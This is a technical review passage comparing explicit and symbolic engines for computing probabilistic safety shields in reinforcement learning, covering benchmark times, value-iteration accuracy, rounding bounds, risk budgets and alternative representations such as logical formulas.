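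Andriushchenko, Bork and colleagues (2024) report the results of QComp 2023, a friendly competition between tools for probabilistic models, in *Tools at the Frontiers of Quantitative Verification*. They ran PRISM-games and Tempest on 16 stochastic games with one processor core, 8 GB of memory and a ten-minute time limit. In these tests, Tempest computed the probability of reaching a target and did not compute a shield. The times are in seconds and include both building and solving the game.

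| Game | States | PRISM-games, explicit | PRISM-games, symbolic | Tempest, explicit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observer | 1,436,404 | over 600 | 240.8 | 12.9 |
| Hallway | 2,025,000 | 50.1 | 4.0 | 101.3 |
| Investors | 14,569,251 | out of memory | 62.8 | 171.2 |
| Navigation, small | 2,592,845 | 544.2 | 16.2 | 518.5 |
| Navigation, large | 17,052,941 | over 600 | 110.8 | over 600 |
| ManyMec | 75,002 | over 600 | over 600 | 98.6 |

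Tempest beat the symbolic engine on 10 of the 16 games and lost on the other 6. Andriushchenko and colleagues conclude that the symbolic engine is faster on most of the larger models and can solve the largest games of any tool they tested. But much of the symbolic engine's lead over explicit storage in the 2022 study arose because the Java program was slow.

This is clearest in the observer game. In 2022, the symbolic engine was about five times as fast as the explicit one on the same question, but Tempest is almost 19 times as fast as the symbolic engine. Part of Tempest's advantage is unrelated to storage, because PRISM-games does a slower and more extensive graph analysis. In the 2022 study, that analysis took more than two thirds of the symbolic engine's time on this game. However, value iteration alone took 67 seconds, so the symbolic engine would probably still have been slower than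 Tempest without the analysis.

In the navigation game, the symbolic engine was still the fastest. On the version with 2.6 million states, it was 32 times as fast as Tempest, which took almost as long as the explicit Java engine. Tempest processed only about 5,000 states per second there, compared with 85,000 in the investor game. The navigation model's states are evidently slow to list in any programming language, and a symbolic engine doesn't have to list them.

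Tempest also solved the investor game with 14.6 million states in 8 GB, although the explicit Java engine had run out of memory on it with 16 GB. The Java program's memory use therefore at least partly caused that failure. Tempest's result also fits the earlier estimate that explicit storage on an ordinary computer reaches its limit at tens of millions of states.

Decision diagrams can be slow on small models too. ManyMec has only 75,002 states, but the symbolic engine took more than ten minutes on it, while Tempest finished in under two.

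The competition also compared two ways of building a model in Storm. One lists the states directly, and the other builds a diagram and then converts it to a sparse matrix. Of 204 models, none of which were shields, the direct method built 202 and the diagram method built 195. The diagram method saved time only on some large models, and even then it was rarely faster than the explicit builder of mcsta, the model checker by Hartmanns and Hermanns. Its measured time includes writing out every state at the end, which a fully symbolic method skips, so the comparison makes diagrams look worse than they are. But it suggests that building models this way wouldn't speed up Tempest much.

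### Storm's engines on ordinary models

For models without an opponent, Hensel and colleagues compared Storm's engines on 96 problems from QComp 2019, including MDPs and several other kinds of probabilistic model. Each problem had a limit of 30 minutes and 12 GB. Storm's hybrid engine builds a diagram and converts the parts needed for numerical work into a sparse matrix.

| Outcome | Explicit | Hybrid | Diagrams only |
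|---|---|---|---|
| Solved correctly | 73 | 67 | 40 |
| Not supported | 0 | 11 | 42 |
| Out of time | 3 | 5 | 4 |
| Out of memory | 16 | 11 | 8 |
| Incorrect result | 4 | 2 | 2 |

The explicit engine solved the most problems, largely because it supports all of them, whereas the diagram engine, for example, doesn't handle continuous-time models. Of the problems each engine supports, the explicit engine solved 76%, the hybrid engine 79% and the diagram engine 74%. These percentages are only a rough guide because each covers a different set of problems, and the unsupported problems may be harder or easier than the rest.

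The engines also complement each other, since several problems were solvable only with the hybrid or the diagram engine. Choosing the best of Storm's seven configurations for each problem would have solved 87. Hensel and colleagues stress that the symbolic engines depend heavily on the structure of the model, so a different selection of problems could change the ranking. Symbolic methods did best on models that had a compact diagram and many states that behaved alike, which Storm could merge before solving. Sparse matrices work better on irregular models.

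Storm can also choose a configuration automatically, based on features such as the number of components and the average range of the variables. With this setting, Storm solved 84 problems. The options it chooses from include explicit storage and two mixed methods, but not the engine that works only on decision diagrams.

### More recent evidence

The comparison of Storm's engines dates from 2020 and the game results from 2023, and both programs have changed since. Searches turned up no newer comparison of explicit and symbolic engines for probabilistic models, though a few publications from 2025 and 2026 touch on the question.

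*Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm* (Volk, Heck and colleagues, 2026) stores an MDP of a children's board game both explicitly and as a decision diagram. The explicit version has 22,469 states and 44,954 transitions, while the diagram stores the transitions in 946 nodes. At 16 bytes per transition and 32 bytes per node, that is about 720 KB against 30 KB. The paper doesn't compare solving times, but value iteration on the explicit version took only 0.015 seconds, so a symbolic method could have saved little time.

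*Scalable Probabilistic Program Verification via Typed Extended Decision Diagrams* (2026) describes a new program based on a different kind of decision diagram. On two of the three problems it discusses, the program clearly outperforms Storm's diagram engine when it has enough processor threads. Both programs are symbolic, so the test doesn't compare either with an explicit one, but it indicates that the older measurements may underestimate what diagrams can do.

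*Exploring and Evaluating Interplays of BPpy with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) compares a BDD-based checker with an explicit one on non-probabilistic models. The BDD-based checker used less memory and was very fast on examples with few events, but its running time rose sharply as the number of events grew.

### What should carry over to shields

Searches also found no experiment that computes the same shield both ways. Tempest can't be used for one until Pranger and Könighofer add their planned symbolic engine. The program that Bloem and colleagues wrote in 2015 used BDDs for its later steps, as does the one in *Synthesis of Admissible Shields* (2019). The 2019 program took between half a second and 17 seconds to compute shields for a map with eight waypoints. Neither publication seems to include a fully explicit run for comparison. *Specification and Optimal Reactive Synthesis of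 Run-time Enforcement Shields* (2019) compares several shield programs on the same specifications, but the times for the other programs come from an earlier paper and were measured on unknown hardware.

The model-building results should carry over best to shielding. A tool builds the same diagram from a PRISM file whether it then computes a shield or a single probability, so a regular shield model should shrink as much as a regular benchmark. The comparison with Tempest suggests this will save the most time where listing the states is slow.

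Graph analysis is nearly the same computation as building an absolute shield, so symbolic storage is promising for shields too. But Kwiatkowska and colleagues measured its advantage against the explicit Java engine, and a good C++ program might reduce or reverse that advantage. In the observer game, the symbolic graph analysis alone took 153 seconds on their machine, while Tempest solved the whole game in 13 seconds on a different machine.

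The value iteration results are harder to apply to probabilistic shields because they come from games with an unbounded horizon. A shield with a horizon of 15 steps stops after 15 sweeps, possibly before the diagrams have grown large, which would help the symbolic engine more than the explicit one. But the diagram that stores every action's risk can be larger than the one that stores each state's minimal risk. Neither effect has been measured.

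Researchers could run most of the missing experiment with existing tools. PRISM-games should be able to solve the MiniGridSafe environments that have an adversary, using either engine. Researchers could enlarge the grid or add adversaries until one engine fails, and count the leaves of the risk diagram after each sweep. They would need new code only to apply the threshold.

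## How accurate are the risk values, and what does saving memory cost?

An exact MTBDD stores the same probabilities as a sparse matrix, and value iteration does the same arithmetic on both. Given the same model, explicit and symbolic engines should therefore report the same risks, except in the last few digits, which depend on the order in which each engine adds numbers. Larger errors come from the numerical method or from deliberately merging similar values to shrink the diagram.

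### Stopping too early

With an unbounded horizon, value iteration stops once the values hardly change. Hahn and Hartmanns note that the values approach their limit but often never reach it, and that the many small changes that would have followed can add up to a large one.

Suppose a drone waits for permission to land. At each step it crashes with probability 0.000003, lands safely with probability 0.000047, and otherwise keeps waiting. The true risk of a crash is therefore 3 in 50, or 0.06. Value iteration starts at 0 and adds at most 0.000003 per sweep. After about 22,000 sweeps, the change falls below one millionth. A program that stops there reports a risk of 0.04, so a shield with a threshold of 0.05 lets the drone wait. Kwiatkowska and colleagues test the relative change instead. With the same limit, the program would stop at about 0.0588, which is closer to the true risk but still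 too low.

Value iteration starts with low values and increases them, so stopping early can only understate the risk, which is more dangerous than overstating it.

Programs that maximize reward often have a reliable stopping rule because they discount the future, multiplying each reward by a factor β below 1 for every step of delay. *SPUDD* (Hoey, St-Aubin and colleagues, 1999) stops when the largest change in any state's value between iterations falls below ε(1 − β)/2β, which guarantees that every value is within ε/2 of the true one. A shield can't use this rule because it can't discount: a crash is just as bad on step 1,000 as on step 1. Without discounting, β is 1 and the threshold is 0, so no change can ever fall below it.

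Sound versions of value iteration guarantee a chosen accuracy without discounting. One way to do this is to compute a second set of values that start at 1 and decrease, except in states that graph analysis has identified as having risk 0, where they stay at 0. The true risk always lies between the two values, and the program stops when the gap is small enough. For the waiting drone, narrowing the gap to 0.001 takes about 138,000 sweeps. A symbolic engine would need two value diagrams instead of one, each with its own leaves.

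Stochastic games need an extra step because loops can keep the upper value above the true risk. Suppose an opponent can either wait or attack, and an attack succeeds with probability 0.3. The true risk is 0.3, but the upper value starts at 1 and stays there, because waiting leads back to the same state, whose value is still 1. The program has to find such loops and lower their upper value to that of the opponent's best action that leaves the loop.

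Pranger and Könighofer added a sound method for games to Tempest in 2026, based on an algorithm by Eisentraut and colleagues. TempestPy now chooses sound methods automatically for both MDPs and games. In one of their experiments, an agent walked beside lava on tiles where it could slip with probability 0.1. The shields used an unbounded horizon with thresholds of 0.01 and 0.001. Both shields kept the number of accidents small, while the unshielded agent kept falling into the lava throughout training. An error of 0.0012, which remains for the drone under the relative rule, would have exceeded the stricter threshold.

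Computing sound results takes extra time. Andriushchenko and colleagues report that the 2020 edition of their tool competition focused on this trade-off between performance and precision.

### Errors near the threshold

If every computed risk is within 0.001 of the true risk, the threshold test can be wrong only for actions whose true risk is within 0.001 of the threshold. There may be very few such actions, but they can matter a lot. In the far/near model, going to "near" has a risk of exactly 0.05. If a sound method gives an upper bound of 0.0500001, a shield with threshold 0.05 blocks the action, and an agent that starts in "far" can never leave. An engineer who wants to accept a risk of 0.05 should set the threshold slightly higher.

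With an absolute threshold, using upper bounds on risk may block safe actions but won't let through actions that exceed the threshold. The relative rule of Jansen and colleagues allows an action if c times its risk is no greater than the smallest risk of any action in that state, so overestimating the smallest risk can make the rule allow actions it should block. A cautious shield would have to use the upper bound for the action's risk and the lower bound for the smallest risk, both of which a sound method supplies.

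### Merging leaves

Trading accuracy for a smaller diagram comes from research on planning, where the values are expected rewards rather than risks. The approximate methods followed SPUDD, which computes exact values by running value iteration on algebraic decision diagrams, another name for MTBDDs. Hoey and colleagues tested SPUDD on a factory agent that must shape, paint and connect two objects. The largest version had 28 on/off variables and 268 million states, but the final value diagram had only 7,431 test nodes and 238 leaves. The computation took about four hours and 378 MB on a workstation with 1 GB of memory. Explicit value iteration finished only the two smallest versions, taking 11 and 41 times as long as SPUDD.

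SPUDD took almost ten times as long as explicit value iteration on the 4,096-state version of a problem from earlier papers. Every state in this problem has its own value.

St-Aubin, Hoey and Boutilier (2000), in *APRICODD*, extended SPUDD to problems with too many distinct values. They point out that even if each variable depends on only a few others at each step, these influences spread over time until many variables affect the value. But many of the resulting values are nearly equal. *Decision-Theoretic Planning* (2011) describes an earlier scheme by Boutilier and Dearden that used this near-equality in decision trees, and APRICODD applies the same idea to decision diagrams.

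In APRICODD, each leaf of the diagram stores the lowest and highest value of a range. After each sweep, the program picks a leaf and merges it with others whose values are close enough to keep the combined range below a limit. It repeats this until no more merges are possible. Nodes that led to different leaves may now lead to the same one, so the diagram's reduction rules can remove or merge them too. The next sweep starts from the smaller diagram. At the end, the program uses the midpoint of each range, which is off by at most half the range's width.

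The table shows some results for a factory problem with 28 on/off variables. The limit is a percentage of the range that the values could span at each sweep. The last column shows how much worse the resulting policy is than the best one.

| Limit | Time (s) | Sweeps | Test nodes | Leaves | Policy error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| exact | 270.9 | 44 | 22,170 | 527 | 0% |
| 1% | 562.4 | 44 | 17,108 | 117 | 0.13% |
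| 3% | 112.7 | 15 | 15,230 | 58 | 5.45% |
| 4% | 68.5 | 12 | 14,510 | 48 | 1.20% |
| 5% | 38.1 | 10 | 11,208 | 38 | 2.48% |
| 10% | 6.2 | 6 | 3,739 | 15 | 11.33% |
| 20% | 0.6 | 4 | 299 | 6 | 16.66% |

Merging removes a much larger share of the leaves than of the test nodes. A limit of 1% cut the number of leaves by 78% but the number of test nodes by only 23%, and the test nodes take up most of the memory. This limit also doubled the running time, because finding leaves to merge takes time and the number of sweeps stayed the same.

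The speedup at 3% came entirely from needing fewer sweeps, because each sweep took about 7.5 seconds, compared with 6.2 for the exact method. A shield with a fixed horizon always needs the same number of sweeps, so it would get no speedup at 3%. At 5%, a sweep took 3.8 seconds, so such a shield would run faster, but an error of 5% of the range would be too large for most shields.

At the 3% limit, the policy error is larger than the limit. St-Aubin and colleagues explain that their guarantee covers the computed values but not the policy derived from them. The policy picks the action with the best computed value at each step, and small errors in these choices can accumulate. The same could happen to a shield's fallback, which picks the action with the lowest estimated risk.

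Reordering the bits may save more memory than merging leaves, and it doesn't reduce accuracy. St-Aubin and colleagues found that, with a limit of 3%, sifting made the diagrams up to seven times smaller than they were with the order the modellers considered natural.

Later work suggests that merging gets harder to use as problems grow. *Efficient Solution Algorithms for Factored MDPs* (2011) compares APRICODD with a method that doesn't rely on leaves. The two did about equally well on problems with up to four or five machines, but on larger ones APRICODD's running time rose rapidly and its policies got worse. A diagram with k leaves can represent only k different values, so each leaf has to cover more states as the problem grows. *Probabilistic Relational Planning with First Order Decision Diagrams* (2014) uses a simpler form of merging, which lowers the precision of the values, and warns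 that the precision must be chosen carefully. *Approximate Dynamic Programming with Affine ADDs* applies approximation to a variant of these diagrams that can also do arithmetic along the branches.

### How much error rounding can cause

None of these programs computed risks for a shield, but for a finite horizon it's easy to work out how large the error can get. Suppose the program rounds every value up to the next multiple of r after each sweep. If no value is more than k·r too high after k sweeps, the next sweep works as follows:

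- The risk of an action is a weighted average of its successors' values, so it is at most k·r too high.
- The minimum over the actions is also at most k·r too high, as is the maximum in an opponent's state.
- Rounding adds at most r, which brings the error to at most (k + 1)·r.

The values start without error. The update never enlarges an existing error, and rounding adds at most r per sweep, so after h sweeps the error is at most h·r. The program always rounds upwards, so no value is below the true risk.

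For a horizon of 20 and a permitted error of 0.01, r can be 0.0005. The diagram then has at most 2,001 leaves, one for each multiple of 0.0005 from 0 to 1. With a threshold of 0.05, the test blocks every action with a true risk above 0.05 and allows every action with a true risk of 0.04 or less. It may block an action with a true risk of 0.045, because the computed risk can be as high as 0.055.

The fallback is an exception to this caution because rounding can change which action has the lowest computed risk. Suppose a state has one action with a true risk of 0.045 and another with 0.054, and rounding raises the first to 0.055 but leaves the second unchanged. Neither computed risk meets the threshold, so the shield allows only the second action, even though its true risk is higher.

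Limiting the number of leaves doesn't guarantee a small diagram. If the rounded risks of 64 million states followed no pattern, the diagram could still need about 38 million nodes, or 1.2 GB at 32 bytes each. A plain list with 8 bytes per state takes 0.5 GB, and rounding shrinks that too, because two bytes are enough to record which of the 2,001 values a state has. Rounding helps the diagram more than the list only if large groups of similar states end up with the same value.

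A fixed step of 0.0005 is also far too coarse for a threshold of 0.001. Rounding in proportion to the value works better. If rounding raises a value by at most 0.476% in each sweep, 20 sweeps raise it by at most 10%. About 2,900 leaves then cover all risks from one millionth to 1, and an action with a true risk of 0.0008 gets a computed risk of at most about 0.0009. Both calculations follow from the equations for risk, but they don't show how large the diagram of a real shield would be.

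### Why the bound fails for an unbounded horizon

The bound grows by 0.0005 with every sweep. The waiting drone needed 22,000 sweeps even with a poor stopping rule, which gives a bound of 11. That bound is meaningless because a probability cannot exceed 1.

The actual error can also be large. If the program rounds to the nearest multiple of 0.0005, the drone's first value of 0.000003 becomes 0. The next sweep starts from 0 again, so the program stops and reports no risk.

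Rounding upwards avoids this but can greatly overstate the risk. Suppose a robot slides along an icy corridor, moving one cell left or right with equal probability at each step. Cell 0 is a safe exit and cell 4,000 is a pit. The true risk in cell i is i/4,000, so it rises by 0.00025 per cell, half the rounding step. The computed risk settles at i/2,000, twice the true value, up to cell 2,000, and at 1 from there on. A shield using these values would treat a robot in cell 2,000 as certain to fall, although it has an even chance of escaping.

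These values are at least safe to use. Once sweeps with upward rounding stop changing the values, an exact sweep wouldn't raise any of them, and values that an exact sweep doesn't raise are always upper bounds on the true risk.

### Safe steps and unsafe runs

Even a shield with exact risks can allow a dangerous run. In the far/near model, a threshold of 0.05 allows the agent to go to "near" and come back, since both actions have a risk of 0.05. An agent that makes this trip 20 times crashes with probability 1 − 0.95²⁰ = 0.64. Each risk is the probability of a crash if the agent returns to "far" and then waits there forever, but the shield doesn't make it wait.

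A designer could divide the permitted risk by the number of decisions. Twenty trips involve 40 decisions, so keeping the total below 0.05 would require a threshold of 0.00125. That threshold is safe, but it blocks even a single trip, which would have used exactly the permitted risk.

Heck and colleagues showed that a step-by-step rule can be too permissive in one problem and too strict in another. Their test shield allowed an action if its risk exceeded that of the safest action by no more than a fixed margin. Tempest uses a fixed threshold, but the two rules are equivalent wherever the safest action has no risk. In a power-management problem with a permitted risk of 0.01 for the whole run, the shield allowed every action that a reward-seeking agent chose, so the agent reached a bad state with probability 0.479, the same as without a shield. In a slippery corridor with a permitted risk of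 0.1, the same kind of shield allowed 2% of the agent's choices, whereas one of the new shields in the same paper allowed 20% and kept the risk at 0.1.

They also prove that no shield of this kind can both keep every run within the permitted risk and never interfere with a safe agent. Suppose an agent starts in one of two rooms with equal probability. Each room has a safe door and a fatal one, and the permitted risk is 0.5. An agent that would take the fatal door in only one of the rooms dies with probability 0.5, so it is safe enough. An agent that would take it in both always dies. When an agent tries to take the fatal door in one room, the shield has no information about what it would have done in the other. If the shield blocks the fatal door in either room, it interferes with a safe agent, but if it blocks neither door, it allows the agent that always dies.

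### Keeping track of risk over a run

Shields with a guarantee for the whole run therefore have to store some information about the past. Heck and colleagues propose several, including an optimistic shield that keeps a running total of how much riskier the agent's choices were than the safest ones, weighted by the probability of getting that far. Once a choice would push the total over the limit, the shield allows only the safest actions. In the far/near model with a permitted risk of 0.1, the first trip adds 0.05 and the second adds 0.95 · 0.05 = 0.0475. A third would bring the total to 0.143, so the shield blocks it. This works here because the agent can take only one path without crashing. But in the two-room example, the total is 0.5 in either room, so the shield allows both fatal doors.

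A pessimistic shield assumes that the agent does the worst possible thing wherever the shield can't observe it. This is always safe, but in the experiments it was no more permissive than a shield that allows only the safest actions.

The most successful shields in the paper start by permitting only the safest actions and relax gradually. After each training episode, the program reviews the choices that the shield blocked and permits a choice if even the worst agent that the shield would then allow stays within the risk limit. In a drone delivery task with a permitted risk of 0.2, this method allowed 54% of a reward-seeking agent's choices, compared with 21% for the strictest shield, and the measured risk was 0.16.

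These shields don't add states to the MDP, but they must store the histories of the choices they permit. For a drone model with 1,859 states, this took 432 MB, whereas the strictest shield took 1.7 MB. A model with 87,000 states needed only 99 MB, so memory use depends more on what the agent tries than on the size of the model. Storing the minimal risks as a diagram would not reduce the memory used by the histories. Heck and colleagues also tested a version that ignores the history. It reduced memory use from about 390 MB to 27 MB in the power-management problem, but in many other cases it blocked considerably more choices.

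*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) gives the agent a risk budget instead. The budget starts at the permitted risk for the whole run. With each action, the agent also chooses how much budget to assign to each possible next state. The probability-weighted average of these amounts can't exceed the current budget, and each amount must be at least the minimal risk of its state.

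In the far/near model, an agent with a budget of 0.1 goes to "near" and still has 0.1. Returning to "far" causes a crash with probability 0.05, and the crash state needs a budget of 1. This leaves (0.1 − 0.05)/0.95 = 0.0526 for "far". A second trip leaves 0.0028, which is less than the 0.05 that "near" requires, so the agent has to stay in "far". The total risk of the two trips is 0.0975.

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, their shield allows only safe policies and can allow every safe policy. This is compatible with the proof by Heck and colleagues because the budget provides information that the shields in that proof lack. In the example with the two rooms, the agent has to divide its budget before it knows which room it will enter. It can reserve enough for the fatal door in one room but not in both.

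The budget enlarges the state space in which the agent learns, because it adds a quantity that can take any value between 0 and 1. Dividing that range into steps of 0.01 would multiply the number of states by 101. The shield doesn't need these extra states, because it can store one risk value for each pair of a state in the original model and a state in the safety rule's automaton, then check the budget when the agent acts.

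More complicated safety rules need more of these quantities. *SC2* (Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli, 2026) handles rules that contain other probabilistic rules, such as a requirement to remain, with high probability, in states from which a later crash is unlikely. It adds a true-or-false value for each condition in the rule and a number between 0 and 1 for each probability in the rule. Its shield is provably safe during and after training.

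The budget method can also use rounded risks, because *Robust Shielding* requires only upper bounds that another sweep wouldn't raise, not exact minimal risks. Upward rounding produces such bounds once the values stop changing, even for an unbounded horizon. An engineer could therefore use a coarse risk diagram and still guarantee safety for the whole run to within the budget, but the starting budget would have to be larger. In the icy corridor, a robot starting in cell 200 has a true risk of 0.05 but would need a starting budget of 0.1.

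## Which other compact representations have been tried?

Rounding shrinks a risk diagram but makes it less accurate. Researchers have also tried to save memory without changing the numbers. Some use diagrams only for the parts of the computation that compress well, and others replace diagrams with logical formulas or decision trees. Most of these methods save memory in only one or two of three stages: building the model, solving it and storing the result.

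### A diagram for the model and an array for the risks

PRISM's hybrid engine stores the model as a diagram and the values in ordinary arrays. In each sweep, it follows every path in the diagram that ends in a nonzero probability and updates the arrays, so a sweep still takes time proportional to the number of transitions.

On the 20 by 20 grid, explicit storage took 240 bytes per state, including 192 for the matrix. The hybrid engine replaces the matrix with a diagram, but computing over a finite horizon still needs two arrays, which take 16 bytes per state. With a fixed threshold, the finished shield adds four bits per state, compared with 32 bytes for a table of risks.

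| Other vehicles | States | Explicit-state | Hybrid, fixed threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 64 million | 15.4 GB | 1.1 GB |
| 3 | 25.6 billion | 6.1 TB | 422 GB |
| 4 | 10.2 trillion | 2.5 PB | 169 TB |

The last column leaves out the model's diagram, which should be small in comparison if the vehicles move independently. A server with 2 TB of memory could now handle three other vehicles instead of two. But the arrays grow by a factor of 400 with each vehicle, just as the matrix did, so a fourth would not fit. The hybrid engine reduces memory use by a factor of about 15 whatever the size of the model, which makes room for nearly four more on/off variables. With three other vehicles, the computation would still take at least the 17 hours estimated earlier, and probably longer, because following paths through a diagram is slower than reading a matrix.

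### Merging equivalent states

A program has to compute fewer values to shrink the arrays. It can compute one value for each group of equivalent states, because equivalent states have the same risk. Two states are equivalent if they are both safe or both unsafe and, for each group, both have the same probability of moving to that group.

Bohy and colleagues describe a symblicit method by Wimmer and colleagues that does the merging on diagrams. It uses strategy iteration, which repeatedly improves a complete strategy:

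1. Store the MDP as an MTBDD.
2. Pick one action for every state. The model then has no choices left, which makes it a Markov chain.
3. Merge the chain's equivalent states, still on diagrams.
4. Write out the merged chain explicitly and solve the equations for its values.
5. Use the values to look for better actions. If there are any, return to step 2 with the improved strategy.

The equations are explicit because they are hard to solve with diagrams. The program needs one equation per group instead of one per state, so the set of equations can be small even if the model is huge. Strategy iteration normally reaches the best strategy after a finite number of rounds, whereas value iteration may only approach the true values.

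Wimmer and colleagues computed long-run average costs, and Bohy and colleagues extended the method to the expected cost of reaching a goal. Neither of these quantities is a risk, but strategy iteration can compute risks too. The resulting risk values would suit a shield because every state belongs to a group and so gets a value. Multiplying the transition diagram by these values would give the risk of every action.

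The memory this saves depends on the model. If the three other vehicles on the grid are interchangeable, up to six states merge into one, which reduces the 25.6 billion states to about 4.3 billion groups. In the warehouse with ten robots, nine of them interchangeable, up to 362,880 states merge into one, but about 3.5 × 10²⁴ groups remain. Merging can also remove irrelevant variables, such as the dots in Pac-Man, even if no engineer has noticed them, as long as the strategy ignores them too.

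States with different risks can never be merged, so a model in which every state has a different risk doesn't shrink at all. These are also the models whose risk diagrams grow too large.

Bohy and colleagues also propose a different data structure for models whose states have a natural order. In their example, a monkey collects items, such as a stick and a box, to reach a bunch of bananas. An extra item never takes away an option, so a program can represent all the states in which the monkey has at least a stick by the single state "stick". Bohy and colleagues report that their programs are more efficient than existing ones on models like this. A drone's battery levels could be ordered similarly, because a drone with more charge can do everything it could do with less. However, most shield models are large because of the positions of other vehicles, which have no such order.

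### Removing states during exploration

Hahn and Hartmanns avoid keeping most states in memory. Their program explores the model twice. The first time, it finds the reachable states and counts each state's predecessors, the other states that lead directly to it. It stores the counts in an MTBDD, which usually stays small because few different counts occur.

The second time, the program writes out the transitions with their probabilities. Once it has explored all of a state's predecessors, it will find no more transitions into that state, so it can eliminate the state by connecting its predecessors directly to its successors.

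In the earlier model of a computer joining a network, "start" leads to "4 left" with probability 0.125. From there, the computer moves on to "3 left" with probability 0.2 or returns to "start" with probability 0.8. Eliminating "4 left" gives "start" a transition to "3 left" with probability 0.125 · 0.2 = 0.025, and one back to itself with probability 0.125 · 0.8 = 0.1. Eliminating the other three checks in the same way leaves three transitions from "start":

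- to "ok" with probability 0.875
- to "error" with probability 0.0002
- back to "start" with probability 0.1248

The loop only delays the outcome, so the program removes it and divides the other two probabilities by 1 − 0.1248 = 0.8752. The probability of reaching "ok" is then 0.99977. Value iteration had reached only 0.99225 after five sweeps. Elimination needs no sweeps, so it can't stop too early. It also holds at most four states of this model in memory, however many checks there are.

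Hahn and Hartmanns tested the method on Markov chains from general model checking, none of which was a shield model. The table shows the largest version of each of four models and a smaller version of one, the anonymity protocol Crowds.

| Model | States | Time (s) | Most states held at once | Peak memory (MB) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical reaction | 1,000,000,001 | 18,807 | 5 | 25 |
| File transfer protocol | 426,378,219 | 9,039 | 1,340 | 41 |
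| Control system | 20,448,060 | 2,914 | 284 | 72 |
| Crowds, smaller | 352,535 | 106 | 17,824 | 10,698 |
| Crowds, larger | 592,060 | 676 | 44,104 | 9,240 |

The chemical model took 25 MB, while a single array of values for its billion states would take 8 GB. The larger Crowds model has less than a thousandth as many states but took 370 times as much memory. Storing it explicitly, at 240 bytes per state, would take only about 142 MB.

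Hahn and Hartmanns attribute the memory use to the number of states and transitions that the program had to hold at once. Eliminating states can increase the number of transitions. For example, eliminating a state with ten predecessors and ten successors removes 20 transitions but can add 100. This can't be the whole explanation, because the program never held more than 356,143 transitions of the larger Crowds model, which would take less than 6 MB at 16 bytes each. The rest may be overhead in the implementation, which they describe as preliminary.

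Shield models with several vehicles probably resemble Crowds more than the chemical reaction, in which each state has at most two neighbours. On the 20 by 20 grid with two other vehicles, all moving at once, the program would reach all 64 million states within about 40 rounds of exploration, adding an average of about 1.6 million states per round. It couldn't eliminate a state until it had explored all the neighbouring states that lead to it.

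The method doesn't produce a shield as it stands, because it leaves only the value of the initial state. An engineer could recover the other values by saving each state's transitions just before eliminating it and then working backwards. In the network model, the value of "1 left" would be 0.8 · 0.99977 = 0.79982. The saved transitions could take as much space as the explicit model, but they could be stored on disk.

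Choices between actions are another obstacle. Hahn and Hartmanns write that the same techniques apply to MDPs, but they give no measurements for them. Suppose an action can lead to three states, each with four actions. Eliminating those states directly would replace the original action with 4³ = 64 actions, one for each combination of later choices.

An online shield needs only a few values at a time, so losing the others would matter less. But the program took about 8 seconds even for a model with 11 states, which is too slow for most agents. The delay may arise because the program first translates each model into C++ code.

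### Safe regions as logical formulas

A formula can also represent the set of states that make it true. A satisfiability solver takes a formula over on/off variables and either finds values that make it true or proves that there are none. It can often do this after trying only a tiny fraction of the combinations.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (Carr, Junges and colleagues, 2022) uses a solver to compute shields for agents that can't fully observe their surroundings. The largest of its six models has 5,976 states, which gives about 10^1,799 sets of states the agent might be in, far too many for a table. Computing the shield took 167 seconds for this model and 2 seconds for the smallest, which has 37 states. The results show that formulas can handle partial observability, but these models are tiny by Tempest's standards, so it remains untested here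 whether formulas can handle billions of states.

Carr and colleagues' shield keeps the agent in situations from which it can avoid the forbidden states with certainty and still reach its goal with probability 1. The goal requirement keeps the agent out of dead ends, where a shield might have to block every action. Building the shield requires knowing only which transitions are possible, so it remains valid if the probabilities in the model are wrong.

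Like any absolute shield, this shield can be needlessly strict about improbable accidents. In one task, the agent has to escape from a faster robot. The shield blocked moves that had only a very small chance of leading to a collision. An unshielded agent made such moves, rarely collided and earned almost as much reward as the shielded one. A probabilistic shield with a risk threshold slightly above zero could have allowed those moves.

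Carr and colleagues also tested whether an agent can eventually do without its shield. If so, a finished robot wouldn't have to store it. They trained agents for 5,000 episodes on each of the six tasks, counted the episodes in which the agent broke the safety rule, and averaged the counts.

| Shield | Violations during training | Violations after training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3,153 | 1,023 |
| Always on | 0 | 0 |
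| Switched off suddenly | 1,867 | 502 |
| Phased out gradually | 27 | 5 |

In the Snake experiments described earlier, by contrast, agents trained with a shield did worse without it than agents that had never had one. The shielded agents lost their shield all at once, which may explain part of the difference. Phasing out a shield frees all the memory it uses but also ends the guarantee.

### Shields over numbers

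A solver for on/off variables can handle a number only if it has a limited range and is encoded in binary. Satisfiability modulo theories extends such solvers to statements like x < 2, where x can be any integer or real number. A shield built this way doesn't need to divide each quantity into a grid, so its size doesn't depend on how fine the grid is.

Rodríguez, Shaik and colleagues (2025), in *Explanations for Unrealizability of Infinite-State Safety Shields*, illustrate the main step, called Boolean abstraction, with a small example. At every step, the environment picks an integer x and the system responds with an integer y. There are two rules:

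- If x is below 2, the next y must be above 1.
- If x is 2 or more, y must be below x.

These rules contain only three comparisons: x < 2, y > 1 and y < x. The program replaces each comparison with a true/false variable and adds a formula that records which combinations the system can bring about. If x is 2, for example, y can't be both above 1 and below x, because there is no integer between 1 and 2. If x is 3, the system can satisfy both by setting y to 2. The program needs to distinguish only three cases for x: below 2, equal to 2 and above 2. This turns a game with infinitely many moves into a finite one that ordinary methods can solve.

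The game may have no shield. Here the environment can pick 1 and then 2. The first move requires the next y to be above 1, and the second requires the same y to be below 2. Rodríguez and colleagues look for sequences like this one, which explain why no shield exists. Their program writes out the rules for a fixed number of steps and uses a solver to search for environment moves that break the rules whatever the system does. Other work from 2025, also co-written by Rodríguez, computes shields over numbers.

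The tests used 16 sets of rules based on industrial examples, with 2 to 19 variables and 2 to 36 comparisons. Boolean abstraction took 3 to 7 seconds, and searching for a fixed sequence of up to 100 environment moves took another 8 to 14 seconds. When the environment could react to the system's moves, the search took 6 to 89 minutes for 10 steps, and half the searches for 20 steps gave no result. All these times are for explaining why a shield doesn't exist, not for computing one, so only the abstraction times are of much use for judging shields.

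The largest set of rules has 36 comparisons, which could in principle be true or false in about 69 billion combinations, but its abstraction took only 5 seconds. The time evidently depends on how the comparisons are connected as well as how many there are.

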